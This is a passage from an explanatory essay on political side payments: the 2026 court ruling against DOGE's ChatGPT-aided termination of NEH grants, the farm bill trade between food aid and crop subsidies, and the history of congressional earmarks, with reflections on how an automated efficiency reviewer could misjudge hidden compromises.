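This review tested grants more for ideology than for efficiency. Fox never asked ChatGPT whether a project cost too much or achieved too little. Saving money played some part, since Cavanaugh described the team's purpose as cutting spending by "useless small agencies", and the two men checked how much of each grant remained unspent. But Collins (2026), in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, quotes one organization's notice that NEH was "repurposing its funding allocations in a new direction". DOGE claimed $163 million in savings, but it announced in the same post that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes", and money redirected to other grantees is not saved.

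The case therefore cannot show how an efficiency optimizer would treat a hidden compromise. ChatGPT labeled the Roman laws grant as DEI, which doesn't show whether it would have called the grant poor value. The procedure is more informative, because an agency could use the same short descriptions, yes-or-no question and unchecked answers to look for waste.

The case also does not show that the grants were worth their cost, because McMahon did not judge the scholarship. The chair nearly always takes the council's advice, which may mean that the council is very careful or that it is too comfortable with the scholars it supports. Some of the more than 1,400 grants were probably poor uses of public money.

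### The ruling of May 7, 2026

McMahon decided the case for the grantees without a trial, on three grounds.

One ground for the ruling was that DOGE had no authority to act. Congress gave the power to make NEH grants to the chair, acting with the council's advice, and gave DOGE no power over them. In another case the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was "purely advisory". McMahon held that an adviser could not overrule the chair, and that McDonald's name on the notices did not make the decision his.

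McMahon also found that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. NEH grants pay for the grantees' own speech, so officials could not withdraw them out of dislike for the views expressed or for the administration that awarded them. The government may choose its own message and decline to fund some activities. The Supreme Court has upheld limits on federally funded family-planning projects, for example, but Congress had written those limits into law.

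Finally, the review denied grantees equal protection of the law by using race, religion, sex and similar traits as reasons to end grants. The government answered that it was prioritizing merit and reducing wasteful spending. McMahon accepted that these aims could be legitimate, but found no evidence that anyone had compared the merit of the projects. The judge wrote that a study of the civil rights movement "is not wasteful because it concerns Black people".

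McMahon did not decide the question that matters most for other AI reviews, which is whether ending grants in bulk, without considering each one, was arbitrary. Some grantees had made that argument, the usual legal complaint about a careless agency decision, but recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether a district court could hear it. If another agency used the same hurried procedure to look for waste, but avoided any test of viewpoint or protected traits and had the proper official sign off, this ruling would not settle whether it had broken the law.

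### Responsibility for the AI's answers

Government lawyers argued that any sorting of grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine Jones saying that the devil made her do it. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and used the answers. Fox called those answers an "intermediary step", but neither Fox nor the government could name any grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with the reason ChatGPT gave. Fox also defended some of the classifications under oath, including the one for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labor during the Holocaust.

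McMahon held that when the government adopts an AI's classifications in its official actions, those classifications count as the government's own under the Constitution. Officials therefore have a reason to check an AI's answers before acting on them, though checking will not reveal a political bargain that nobody recorded.

### The appeals

McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations. The Authors Guild, a writers' association and one of the plaintiffs, says the order requires the government to withdraw every notice and restore the grants, and that it covers a class of about 1,400 grantees.

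The government appealed on July 6, 2026. In a letter that month, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), also a plaintiff, told grantees that the government still had to comply during the appeal and urged them to file for reinstatement by July 13. The learned societies are separately appealing McMahon's 2025 dismissal of their claims over the closing of NEH offices and programs. In its statement on the ruling, ACLS (2026) said that the federal appeals court in New York would hear arguments about those claims on May 29.

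### A statute as the record of a bargain

A majority in Congress agreed to quite specific instructions in the statute that created NEH. Congress told the agency to support work that reflects the culture of "a minority, inner city, rural, or tribal community". It also asked NEH to reach people who would otherwise miss out for geographic or economic reasons, and to give particular regard to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions.

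If a grantee substantially fails to do what the grant was for, the statute also lets the chair hold that against future applications, forbid the grantee to use NEH's name, or require a disclaimer on published work. The list does not include canceling grants because a new administration has other priorities. A government-wide regulation does let agencies end awards that no longer serve their priorities, but only "to the extent authorized by law".

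The statute was public, but McMahon found nothing to suggest that Fox or Cavanaugh had read it. Giving it to ChatGPT would probably not have helped, because Fox asked whether projects related to DEI. One of the flagged projects would have digitized African American newspapers from California. Congress had asked for work of this kind, but it also relates to DEI, so the answer would still have been yes. Asking whether the law directs NEH to support such a project would have produced a very different list.

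The written terms later helped the grantees because they gave a court something to enforce, but enforcement was slow. McMahon temporarily blocked the terminations in July 2025, and the final ruling came 13 months after the notices. By then Lee Jasperse, a teaching fellow at the University of Chicago, had lost a research fellowship that depended on $30,000 from NEH. Someone with only a spoken promise of a project would have had even less protection, because they would have had no written terms to show a judge.

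The statute also does not record who insisted on the words "rural" or "tribal", or what, if anything, they offered in return. A reviewer can learn from it what Congress wanted to protect, but not whose support Congress might lose by removing that protection.

### The state humanities councils

The most likely side payment in NEH's budget is the money for state humanities councils, which run programs in their own states. The law guarantees the councils a share of the agency's funds and protects them more firmly than other grantees. The chair must give a council notice and offer a hearing before cutting it off, and even then may only withhold further grants until the council corrects the problem or arranges to repay misused money. The administration terminated grants to the states anyway. Those grants were not part of McMahon's case, and Oregon's council is among the groups challenging the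 terminations in a separate lawsuit.

The councils look like the local projects in Weingast's model of Congress, because money in every state gives every senator a local reason to support a national agency. An efficiency optimizer might object that dozens of councils, each with its own staff and overhead, cost more than a single national office would.

But the guaranteed share may have nothing to do with vote trading. Congress told NEH to reach people whom geography or poverty would otherwise exclude, and local councils are a sensible way to do that. Proving that legislators supported the agency in exchange for the share would take evidence from the negotiations, such as a record of a senator refusing to renew the agency until the share went into the bill. McMahon's ruling does not cover that history, so it supports treating the councils only as a possible compromise.

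## The farm bill: food aid traded for crop subsidies

The farm bill offers much better evidence of a political trade than the state humanities councils, which nobody has shown were part of one. The bill, which Congress is supposed to renew about every five years, sets federal farm policy and funds SNAP, the food-aid program once known as food stamps. Members from farm districts want crop subsidies, many members from cities want food aid, and each group has usually voted for the other's program. No AI took part in this trade or in the attempts to undo it. But Congress has tried several times to cut the food aid, most recently in 2025, so there is a record of what followed.

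### How food stamps joined the farm bill

Farm subsidies began three decades before the food stamp program, and by the 1950s they were in trouble. *History and the 2024 House Farm Bill* (Coppess, 2024) describes a long quarrel between Southern cotton growers and Midwestern corn growers. When the government limited the acres that farmers could plant with cotton and wheat, many planted corn instead, which gave the corn growers a surplus too. In 1962 the House defeated a farm bill for the first time. A year later wheat farmers rejected the new policy for their crop in a referendum.

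Southern Democrats on the House Agriculture Committee had also repeatedly blocked food stamps, and the program's supporters were increasingly ready to retaliate against farm legislation. In 1964 the House paired votes on the Food Stamp Act with votes on changes to cotton and wheat policy, and both passed. Congress moved food stamps into the farm bill in 1973, and the combined package did not lose a House floor vote for the next 40 years.

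That record suggests a successful trade, but Ferejohn (1986), in *Logrolling in an Institutional Context*, a study of food stamp legislation, argues that saying a law passed because of a logroll is "no explanation at all". A majority would always have preferred some other package, so an explanation must also show why Congress chose this one. Part of the answer is probably that the Agriculture Committee controlled both food stamps and crop subsidies. Supporters of food stamps had to get past the committee's farm members, who needed votes that those supporters could withhold.

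The food aid half of the farm bill is much larger than the farm half. Coppess notes that fewer than 500,000 farms received government payments in 2022, while SNAP helped more than 40 million people in an average month. In early 2024 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, projected that SNAP would cost $1.15 trillion over ten years, four times as much as farm payments, conservation and crop insurance combined.

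### Why trading can lead to overspending

The economist Gordon Tullock gave an early account of such trades in "Problems of Majority Voting" (1959). He imagined a township of 100 farmers in which each local road serves only four or five of them. The farmers all pay for repairs through taxes and vote on each repair separately. If they all vote in their own interest, every repair fails, because at least 95 farmers would pay for a road they don't use.

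The farmers can get around this by trading votes. Suppose 51 of them agree to support repairs to one another's roads. Together they pay only 51 percent of the cost, so they gain from any repair worth more than 51 percent of its cost. A $1,000 repair worth $600 to the people on that road would cost the group $510, so the group would approve it, although the township as a whole would lose $400. Tullock concluded that the farmers would spend too much on roads.

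Vote trading also allows good repairs to pass. A $1,000 repair worth $3,000 would fail in a separate vote for the same reason as the bad one. Buchanan and Tullock's later defense of vote trading rests on cases like this. Crop subsidies similarly matter a lot to a small number of farms and cost each taxpayer fairly little, but the same is true of the $600 road. An auditor therefore can't tell from farm members' strong feelings whether the subsidy is worth its cost.

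### How trades can leave everyone worse off

In "The Paradox of Vote Trading" (1973), the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams described how each trade can benefit the two members who make it while all the trades together leave every member worse off.

In a simplified version, legislators A, B and C each want two local projects. Each project is worth 5 to the legislator who wants it and costs 6, which the three districts split equally at 2 each. Any project would fail two to one in a separate vote. Each pair of legislators then makes a deal to pass one project apiece. In each deal, each partner gains 5 and pays 2 for each of the two projects, for a net gain of 1, while the third legislator pays 4 and gets nothing.

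| Deal | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +1 | +1 | −4 | −2 |
| B and C | −4 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| A and C | +1 | −4 | +1 | −2 |
| All three deals | −2 | −2 | −2 | −6 |

If A refuses to trade and B and C make their deal anyway, A ends up with −4, compared with −2 if it trades with both. Everyone would be better off with no deals, but each pair gains by making one whatever the other pairs do.

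The paradox arises here because the projects cost more than they are worth. If each project were worth 7 instead of 5, the legislators making a deal would each gain 3 from it, and all three legislators would end up with a net gain of 2.

The same numbers illustrate Ferejohn's point. Suppose A and B have made their deal, which leaves C with −4. C can offer to help pass B's project alone, which would give B +3 instead of +1 and C −2 instead of −4. But A and C would both prefer no projects to B's alone, and A and B would both prefer their original deal to no projects. For every possible package, two of the three legislators prefer another, so the result depends on who may make proposals and when the bargaining stops, as well as on the legislators' preferences.

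In "Trading Votes for Votes" (2019), the economists Alessandra Casella and Thomas Palfrey later proved that legislators can always reach a point at which nobody wants to make another trade. If groups of any size may trade, and not only pairs, there is no alternative that everybody would prefer to the result. In the example above, all three legislators would agree to drop the projects. This removes the paradox, but a majority can still gain less than the minority loses. In "Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?" (2021), Casella and Antonin Macé reviewed the theory and experiments and concluded that vote trading is typically inefficient. They found more encouraging results for systems that let people save up their votes and use them on the decisions they care about most.

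Laboratory experiments support some of this theory. When Casella and Palfrey had participants trade votes over several issues, the votes ended up distributed in roughly the pattern the theory predicted, but not by the predicted steps. In "Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders" (2014), Casella, Palfrey and Sébastien Turban let participants buy and sell votes on a single decision. When a leader traded on behalf of each side, the minority won less often than its strength of feeling justified, but the group did better than with no trading. In an open market without leaders, the minority won too often, and trading could leave the group worse off. Members of Congress cannot lawfully buy votes with money, so the experiment is only a rough guide to the farm bill, but it suggests that strong party leaders may improve vote trading as well as obstruct it.

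### Making a trade last

Tullock's farmers could vote on all their roads on the same day. A trade is harder to keep when one side gets its benefit first, as in the first section's example of a bridge that has already been built. That side can later vote to take back what it gave in return.

Weingast and Marshall argued that members of Congress rely on committees to deal with this problem. A committee can keep bills on its subject from reaching the floor, so members who want to protect a program can seek seats on the committee that controls it instead of depending on a promise from colleagues who have already received their side of the bargain.

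The farm bill also protects the bargain by putting both halves in one bill, so neither side has to vote first and trust the other. The bill expires, which brings both sides back to negotiate. If they fail to renew or extend it, parts of a 1949 farm law take effect again. Lawrence (2015) reports in *Profiles in negotiation*, a Brookings Institution case study, that farm groups see the old law as their failsafe because it would drive milk prices up to $7 a gallon, which nobody in Congress wants.

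None of this stops Congress from changing one half of the package through some other law, which it did in 2025.

### Testing for trades in farm bill votes

It is hard to prove that a member voted for something because of a trade. In "The Effects of Logrolling on Congressional Voting" (1992), the economist Thomas Stratmann looked for statistical evidence of such trades in House votes on amendments to the 1985 farm bill. Some of the amendments would have cut support for a single commodity, such as sugar or peanuts. A member from a sugar district has an obvious reason to protect sugar but little reason to protect peanuts. After accounting for members' own farm interests and other influences, Stratmann found that a vote for one commodity still helped to predict a vote for another, as one would expect if members were trading.

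This is good evidence of trading among farm interests, but it does not measure the larger trade between farm support and food stamps. Members who believe in helping farmers would tend to vote for both sugar and peanuts even without a trade, so the finding depends on how well Stratmann's other variables captured such beliefs.

Other research gives less importance to trades. *Why do members of congress support agricultural protection?* (Bellemare and Carnes, 2015) found that electoral incentives explained much of the difference in members' votes on farm issues, and that personal preferences and lobbying also played a part. An article from FEE, a free-market foundation, describes research on members of Congress with personal connections, who were most likely to trade votes when only one of them had a stake in the result. The trades did not appear to change which bills passed. If that were true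 of the farm bill, an optimizer could cut either food aid or crop subsidies without much risk to the other. Events since 2013 provide a partial test of this.

### The defeats of 2013 and 2018

The Republicans who won the House in 2010 included many newcomers from the Tea Party movement who wanted deep spending cuts. SNAP was an obvious target. According to Lawrence, it had grown from 28.2 million recipients and $37.6 billion in 2008 to 47.6 million recipients and nearly $80 billion in 2013, partly because of the recession and partly because Congress and the states had made it more generous and easier to join. The newcomers were less familiar with how it helped farm bills win support. "They had not been around and didn't understand how you built broader support," a Republican aide told Lawrence. An AI reviewer that lacks information about a bargain could make the same mistake, though some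 of these members would probably have wanted the cuts anyway.

In June 2013 the House voted down a farm bill that would have cut food stamps by $20.5 billion over ten years. The vote was 234 to 195, according to Ballotpedia's *United States Farm Bill 2013*. Republican leaders then split the package. In July the House voted 216 to 208 for a bill containing only farm programs. In September it voted 217 to 210 for a separate measure that would have cut food stamps by almost $40 billion, with no Democrats in favor.

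So the majority party could pass each half in the House without the other, but it could not get the two bills through the Senate, which Democrats controlled. Congress put the halves back together in the law it passed in early 2014, which cut food stamps by about $8 billion. Critics of SNAP therefore got a cut, though a much smaller one than either House bill had proposed.

The next renewal, in 2018, went much the same way. The House Agriculture Committee approved a bill with only Republican votes after a fight over cutting SNAP, and the full House defeated it. Some conservative Republicans voted no to force action on an immigration bill, so the defeat is weaker evidence that the trade had broken down than it first appears. The House passed the farm bill on a second try a month later, again without Democratic votes. After the midterm elections, House and Senate negotiators agreed on a compromise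 that became law in December.

### The 2025 law

In 2025 Republicans changed both food aid and crop subsidies outside the farm bill. They used reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The resulting law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, cut SNAP funding by $186 billion, according to *Has the farm bill hit a dead end?* (Garza, 2026), and raised support for crops. No Democrat voted for it. Farm members got much of what they usually get from a farm bill without having to agree to food aid in return.

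The law's shift of some SNAP benefit costs to states has dominated the negotiations since. The federal government now pays the full cost of benefits, but states decide who qualifies and for how much, so they have little financial reason to avoid mistakes. Henderson (2026), in *Farm Bill Deal Delays SNAP Cost Shift to States by Two Years*, reports a payment error rate of 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, or about $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. From October 2027, the law requires most states with error rates of 6 percent or more to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of their benefit costs.

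The argument for making states share the cost is sound, but the savings are less clear. CBO estimates that the rule could save the federal government up to $41 billion over a decade, according to The Highland County Press' *New version of farm bill delays Republicans' SNAP changes by two years*. Unless states reduce their errors or drop people from the program, they will have to pay that money themselves, and the public will save nothing.

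The rule also has an exception that looks like a mistake. States with error rates of at least 13.34 percent qualify for extra time before they must pay, according to Koons (2026) in *Why the Farm Bill proposal failed in US Senate Ag committee*. So a state that improved from 14 percent to 12 percent could have to start paying sooner. Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, called this "completely irrational".

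The exception may have a political explanation. Alaska had one of the highest error rates, and Roll Call's *Farm bill rejected in partisan split over food stamp cost-sharing* (2026) quotes Senator Amy Klobuchar, the top Democrat on the Senate Agriculture Committee, as saying that Republicans added the exception to win the vote of Lisa Murkowski of Alaska. The bill passed the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie, so it would have failed without Murkowski's vote. Klobuchar opposed the law, which gave her a reason to describe the exception this way, and it could also be defended as giving the states with the worst problems more time to fix them. But if Klobuchar is right, a clause that weakens the law's effort to reduce SNAP errors was a hidden compromise that allowed the whole law to pass. A reviewer looking for waste would have good reason to flag the clause, and could not learn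 of Murkowski's role from an error-rate threshold.

### The farm bill fight of 2026

Republicans still wanted a farm bill for the programs the 2025 law had not covered. In March 2026, as the House Agriculture Committee debated its version, the committee's top Democrat, Angie Craig, told Republicans that by separating food and farm programs "you have destroyed the farm bill coalition". Brown (2026) noted in *Democrats say the farm bill coalition is dead* that this could make farm programs much harder to pass if Democrats won the midterm elections. The House passed its bill on April 30, 224 to 200.

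The Senate Agriculture Committee rejected its own version on August 6 by 10 votes to 11. Democrats said they supported much of the bill, which contained many of their proposals. Republicans had offered to delay the new state payments by one year, but Democrats refused to vote for the bill unless all states got a two-year delay. The committee's Republican chairman, John Boozman, said one year was the best deal he could get from the White House.

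Two Republicans, Mitch McConnell and Tommy Tuberville, missed that vote. When McConnell returned in September, the committee approved the bill 12 to 11 on party lines (Magnuson, 2026, *Ag Committee advances Farm Bill 2.0 to uncertain future in full Senate*; Brookings Radio, 2026, *Senate Ag Committee Advances Federal Farm Bill*). The absences therefore contributed a good deal to the August defeat. On the Senate floor, however, even with full attendance, the 53 Republicans needed at least seven votes from outside the party to reach 60.

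On December 6 the leaders of both agriculture committees, two Republicans and two Democrats, released a negotiated bill with the two-year delay. Higham (2026), in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*, reports that until the November midterms Republicans had held to a one-year delay. They were also short of time. Moynihan (2026), in *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*, reports that at the end of November the deadline was less than three weeks away, with Democrats due to take over after it.

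The bill contains other signs of bargaining. It would allow what corn growers had sought for years, year-round sales of E15, a gasoline blend with more ethanol. It leaves out a provision that would have overridden state rules on housing farm animals, such as California's space requirements for pigs. Henderson notes that the Agriculture Department would study the subject instead. Pork producers wanted the override, and the study may be there partly to console them. If so, a reviewer a few years from now might see only the cost of a report that nobody seemed to need.

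The reaction suggests that the delay mattered to both sides. In *Hayes Welcomes the Bipartisan Farm Bill Agreement* (2026), Congresswoman Jahana Hayes promised to vote for the bill. The Connecticut Democrat had led 204 House Democrats in asking for action on the state payments. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of more than 30 conservative Republicans, called the delay "unacceptable", according to Times Republican's *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance* (2026). As of December 7, neither chamber had voted on the deal. Senate leaders were considering adding it to a government funding package due by December 11.

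### A broken trade or a party fight

Party polarization could explain much of this history even if no trade took place. As the parties moved apart, members may have become less willing to vote for anything the other side wanted. Coppess blames partisan pressure combined with tight budget rules, and Lawrence reports that ideology overtook geography as the main dividing line in the 2014 negotiations. Votes in the House Agriculture Committee fit this account. The committee approved the 2007 bill by voice vote, effectively without opposition, but 11 members voted against the 2012 bill, 20 against the 2018 bill and 21 against the 2024 bill. All of this happened before the 2025 law, so that law can't have started the decline.

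But the dates don't settle the question, because the 2013 and 2018 fights were also about cutting food aid. Members who thought their half of a trade was threatened would have voted no in those years too.

The 2026 negotiations are more revealing, and they are strong evidence that members were still trading. Democrats said what concessions they wanted, and their lead negotiators endorsed the farm bill once Republicans agreed to them. No concession would have changed their minds if they had opposed the bill only because Republicans had written it. The midterms seem to have changed the terms by giving Democrats more power to wait.

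There is also evidence of partisanship. At the August meeting, the Iowa Republican Chuck Grassley declined to support an amendment based on a bill he had worked on with a Democrat. He said he could not vote for something he agreed with because the meeting had become partisan. A member who turns down his own proposal gains little from a trade, at least in the short run.

The two explanations can both be right. In a later paper on welfare policy in the 1980s, Ferejohn argued that each program rests on its own set of interests, and that these help explain which programs changed and when. Polarization may have weakened one of the interests behind food stamps by making rural Republicans less willing to back food aid in exchange for farm support. The 2025 law then let them get farm support without backing food aid, which on this view is why the trade ended.

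Breaking the bargain has done less damage so far than in the first section's example, where cutting a local project makes the whole bill fail. Congress kept farm programs going by extending the 2018 law, and it raised crop support through the 2025 law. The main loss has been delay, as proposals from more than 100 bills with bipartisan support waited in the Senate's version while members argued about SNAP.

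Breaking the trade may have been worthwhile for the people who wanted to cut SNAP. If the $41 billion in federal savings from state payments came in evenly, a two-year delay would give up about $8 billion, a small amount next to the total cut of $186 billion. But 5.7 million Americans have already lost SNAP benefits, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a progressive research group.

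### Whether the package protects waste

Critics on the right have long argued that the trade itself is the problem. Andrew Moylan of R Street, a free-market think tank, says in its *Amendments would take food-stamp funding out of farm bill* that the two halves are together only for logrolling. Both then pass without real changes, and Moylan thinks each would have a better chance of reform in a separate bill. The Washington Times (2013) argued that such a trade keeps spending high because it has to satisfy both sides. It also reported that, before the June 2013 defeat, House leaders would not allow a vote on splitting the package because they thought the pairing was the key to passing it.

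The history of direct payments supports the critics. From 1996 the government sent money to farmers and landowners regardless of prices or losses. By 2011 this cost about $5 billion a year, when farm incomes were at record highs. One Republican aide told Lawrence that the payments "had become indefensible". They looked like waste by almost any standard, yet they lasted until the 2014 law.

A small catfish inspection program also survived. Ballotpedia notes that the Food and Drug Administration already ran an identical one, and that the Obama administration and senators from both parties wanted to end the duplicate.

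Yet the negotiators who ended direct payments did so as part of the package. In 2011 they agreed on $23 billion in cuts over ten years, with $12 billion from crop support, $7 billion from food stamps and $4 billion from conservation. Democrats did not want to cut food stamps, but one negotiator told Lawrence that they "had to do something reciprocal" to get cuts on the farm side. They targeted a rule that some states were exploiting by giving households as little as 10 cents a year in heating aid, which entitled those households to more food stamps even if their heating bills were not high. Each side gave up something that was hard to defend, and most of the plan survived into the 2014 law.

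This suggests that an efficiency optimizer dealing with a known bargain could look for weak spending on both sides and propose cutting it at the same time, so that neither side has reason to think the other has cheated. This takes longer than canceling one item, and it works only if the optimizer knows who is on each side.

It may also save less than it appears to. Ending direct payments should have saved about $50 billion over ten years, but the 2011 plan cut crop support by only $12 billion. Most of the difference went into new payments that farmers would receive when prices or revenues fell. These had a clearer purpose than the old payments because they required a loss. But the critics' prediction that the trade would keep spending high was largely right for crop support.

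## Earmarks: the ban of 2011 and the return of 2021

The farm bill trades one large program for another. Earmarks are much smaller side payments, each for a single local project such as a bridge or a university laboratory. Congress banned them in 2011, after years of complaints about waste and corruption, and brought them back in 2021 under stricter rules. The ban and return are the nearest thing in American politics to a test of what happens when a reformer removes side payments all at once.

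### How an earmark buys a vote

In *Greasing the Wheels* (2004), the political scientist Diana Evans argues that most members of Congress have little reason to work for a national measure such as tax reform. It may help voters everywhere, but few of them will credit their own representative for it. Voters are more likely to credit their representative for a new highway interchange, because they can believe that nobody else in Washington would have bothered to get it. A leader who wants the national measure can therefore offer members local projects in exchange for their votes.

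Evans's first example is the tax reform of 1985 and 1986, which lowered personal tax rates and closed loopholes. Hours before a committee vote, chairman Dan Rostenkowski called members to tell them about tax breaks he had added for them, including breaks for stadiums in Cleveland and Miami and parking garages in Memphis. Members who planned to vote no got nothing. An efficiency optimizer would have been right to object to a tax break for parking garages in a bill meant to close loopholes, but removing it could have lost Rostenkowski a vote he needed.

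Earlier theorists, including Weingast, had mostly studied bills made up entirely of local projects, which must include something for a majority of members to pass. A national bill already has some support on its merits, so its leaders only have to use projects to win the votes they lack. Evans (2011) reports in *Pork Barrel Politics* that the leaders of the House public works committee put projects for just 76 members, about 17 percent of the House, into the 1987 highway bill.

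Winning votes then took more projects. Members who would have voted for the bill anyway could see that those who hesitated got projects, which gave them a reason to hide their support. In the next highway bill, in 1991, 60 percent of House members got projects, and in the 1998 bill, 86 percent of districts did. This is the second legislator's bluff from the three-legislator example, but here it seems to have spread through most of the House. Bluffing may not explain all of the growth, because the 1998 bill also gave more projects to majority-party members who faced close elections.

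According to Cohn's *Roll Out the Barrel*, the committee's chairman, Bud Shuster, had nearly 400 votes for his bill by 1998, when 218 would have been enough. Some of the projects must have gone to members whose votes he did not need. Tim Groseclose and James Snyder's "Buying Supermajorities" (1996) seems to offer only a weak justification for a margin of about 180 votes. It showed that a leader can sometimes save money by buying more than a bare majority, because opponents then have to win back many members instead of one or two.

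### Where the exchange worked and where it failed

Evans tested the theory by examining which members got projects and then whether those members voted with the leaders who had provided them. Evans explains in *Highway Demonstration Projects and Voting on the Federal Highway Program*, a chapter of the book, that a controversial bill has to survive other votes before the final one. The tests therefore measure support for the leaders' positions, since members' votes for a bill containing their own projects would prove little.

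The evidence is strongest for highways. Evans writes in *A return to earmarks could grease the wheels in Congress* (The Conversation, 2018) that this research and separate work by Frances Lee found that earmarks helped leaders pass three very large highway bills despite serious policy disputes.

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) was a harder case because President Clinton had to work with Republican leaders in the House instead of his own party's. The House approved it in November 1993 by 234 votes to 200, so 17 members could have defeated it by switching sides. According to *Presidential Bargaining with Congress*, the book's chapter on NAFTA, the result was in doubt until a week before the vote, and the administration won only after making a series of concessions to local interests that felt threatened by freer trade. These included favorable treatment for growers of tomatoes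 and of broomcorn, the plant used to make brooms.

Meyers (2006), reviewing Evans's book and four others in *The Return of Budget Deficits in the United States*, sums up the results for highways, NAFTA and Senate spending bills. In most cases leaders held their coalitions together with local projects, but they also spent more on those projects over time.

The effect of projects is hard to measure because these findings come from votes that leaders were trying to win. Comparing recipients with other members would understate the effect if leaders gave projects to waverers, who were less friendly to the bill from the start, and overstate it if leaders rewarded loyal friends. Evans's study of who received projects helps with this problem, but leaders also learn things from talking to members that no data set contains.

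The effect was weakest in the Senate. In 1994 earmarks in spending bills helped the subcommittee chairs who wrote the bills win senators' support for their positions. Earmarks worked less well after Republicans took control in 1995, and by 2000 Evans found no effect, although earmarks had become more numerous and more expensive. One Senate aide told Evans that more of the votes were on issues where senators had to side with their party. Another blamed leaders for not taking projects away from members who "vote no and take the dough."

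An earmark that was a side payment in 1994 may have become a captured benefit by 2000, and the budget would not show the change.

### The law of 1/n

The best-known economic argument that earmarks are wasteful comes from "The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs" (1981), by Barry Weingast, Kenneth Shepsle and Christopher Johnsen. Economists call it the law of 1/n. Suppose that n districts split the cost of every project equally. A project of size x brings its own district a benefit of b(x) and costs c(x) in total. The country gains from enlarging the project as long as the next unit is worth more than it costs, so the best size is where b′(x) = c′(x). (The prime means the benefit or cost of one more unit.) But the district pays only one nth of the cost, so its representative wants to keep going until

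b′(x) = c′(x) / n.

The more districts there are to share the bill, the larger the project each of them wants.

Suppose a district wants a new road. The first mile is worth $10 million to the people who live there, the second $9 million, and so on down to $1 million for the tenth. Each mile costs $5.5 million to build.

| Districts sharing the cost | Miles the district wants | Benefit | Total cost | Net value |
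|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $40 million | $27.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 3 | 9 | $54 million | $49.5 million | $4.5 million |
| 435 | 10 | $55 million | $55 million | 0 |

If 435 districts share the cost, as in the House, a district pays less than $13,000 for its own tenth mile, so its representative has good reason to ask for it. If all 435 representatives do the same, each district gets a road worth $55 million and pays $55 million in taxes for everyone's roads. Each district would have been $12.5 million better off if they had all built five miles.

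In practice the incentive can be even stronger. Evans points out that members can present construction spending as a benefit to the district, even though economists count it as a cost. But the law assumes that Congress approves whatever each member asks for. If Congress limits the total, a longer road for one member means less money for the others, and overspending is easier to contain.

The law concerns the size of projects, which suggests shrinking them rather than canceling them. In the example, canceling the ten-mile road gains nothing, because it saves $55 million and loses a road worth the same amount. Shortening it to five miles saves $27.5 million and loses only $15 million in benefits. It might also keep the member's vote, if five miles is enough to claim credit for. An AI reviewer limited to "keep" or "cancel" would miss this option.

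### Committee seats and bribes

A large share of earmark money went to the members who wrote the spending bills, which suggests that leaders did not use earmarks only to win over doubtful members. Austin Clemens, Michael Crespin and Charles Finocchiaro studied House earmarks from 2007 and 2008, after new rules made sponsors' names public. Finocchiaro (2015), in *In Congress, committees are still at the center of pork barrel politics*, reports that members of the Appropriations Committee got about 150 percent more earmark money than ordinary members, after allowing for other factors. The committee's senior Republican, Jerry Lewis, got nearly 900 percent more.

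The parties divided the money roughly 60 to 40 in favor of the majority, a split that congressional staff described as a long-standing understanding. A fixed split looks more like a custom than bargaining over particular votes.

Researchers disagree about whether party leaders also used earmarks to protect members in close races. Finocchiaro and two coauthors found that the most vulnerable members did not gain the most, but *Assessing the Allocation of Pork* (Engstrom and Vanberg) found that leaders did direct earmarks to these members. The advantage of a committee seat is less disputed, and *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Knight 2004) also found it in transportation projects from 1991 and 1998.

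Evans's partial defense is that committee leaders want their own members united behind a bill because the rest of the chamber takes cues from them. That could justify some extra projects for the committee, but it is hard to believe that Lewis's support was worth ten times as much as anyone else's.

Some earmarks were corrupt. Randy "Duke" Cunningham, a California Republican, took at least $2.4 million in bribes for steering defense projects to a favored contractor, according to LegBranch's *Congressional Earmarks*. The bribes did not win anyone's support for a national law. In 2005 House Speaker Dennis Hastert secured $207 million for a proposed parkway outside Chicago that Reason's *Bringing Earmarks Back Won't Fix Congress* calls "the highway to Dennis Hastert's farm". The most famous earmark, Alaska's "Bridge to Nowhere", would have served an island with about 50 residents.

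### What changed when Congress stopped

The cost of earmarks grew from $3.1 billion in 1991 to $29 billion in 2006, then fell to $16.5 billion by fiscal year 2010, after Congress tightened the rules. Republicans won the House in 2010 after campaigning against wasteful spending, and banned earmarks for their own members. In January 2011 President Obama promised to veto any bill containing earmarks (Open the Books, *Lessons from the Earmark Moratorium for the DOGE Era*, 2025).

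After the ban, the number of bills becoming law fell to its lowest level in 20 years, according to *Pork-Barrel Politics and Polarization* (2019), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Congress is supposed to pass 12 separate spending bills a year, or 84 between the start of the ban and fiscal year 2018, but Evans reports that it passed only one of them separately. It otherwise funded the government through huge combined bills and extensions of old budgets, which members had little chance to examine.

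Frisch and Kelly (2013), in *Lack of Earmarks Makes Congress Harder to Lead*, partly blame the ban for the decline in the number of laws Congress passed. They reject polarization as a full explanation because the previous few Congresses were also highly polarized and still passed a fair number of laws. But in the 2010 election, Democrats also lost the House while keeping the Senate and the presidency. Divided government and a large group of new members who wanted to cut spending could have caused a similar decline even if earmarks had continued.

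Congress did not choose the earmark ban at random. An analysis published by Good Authority, a political science site, found that when senators voted on a ban in late 2010, Republicans were more likely to support it, while senior senators, Appropriations Committee members and those who received many earmarks were more likely to oppose it. The ban therefore passed when the members who least wanted to bargain with earmarks were gaining power, and those members might have been harder to persuade with earmarks anyway.

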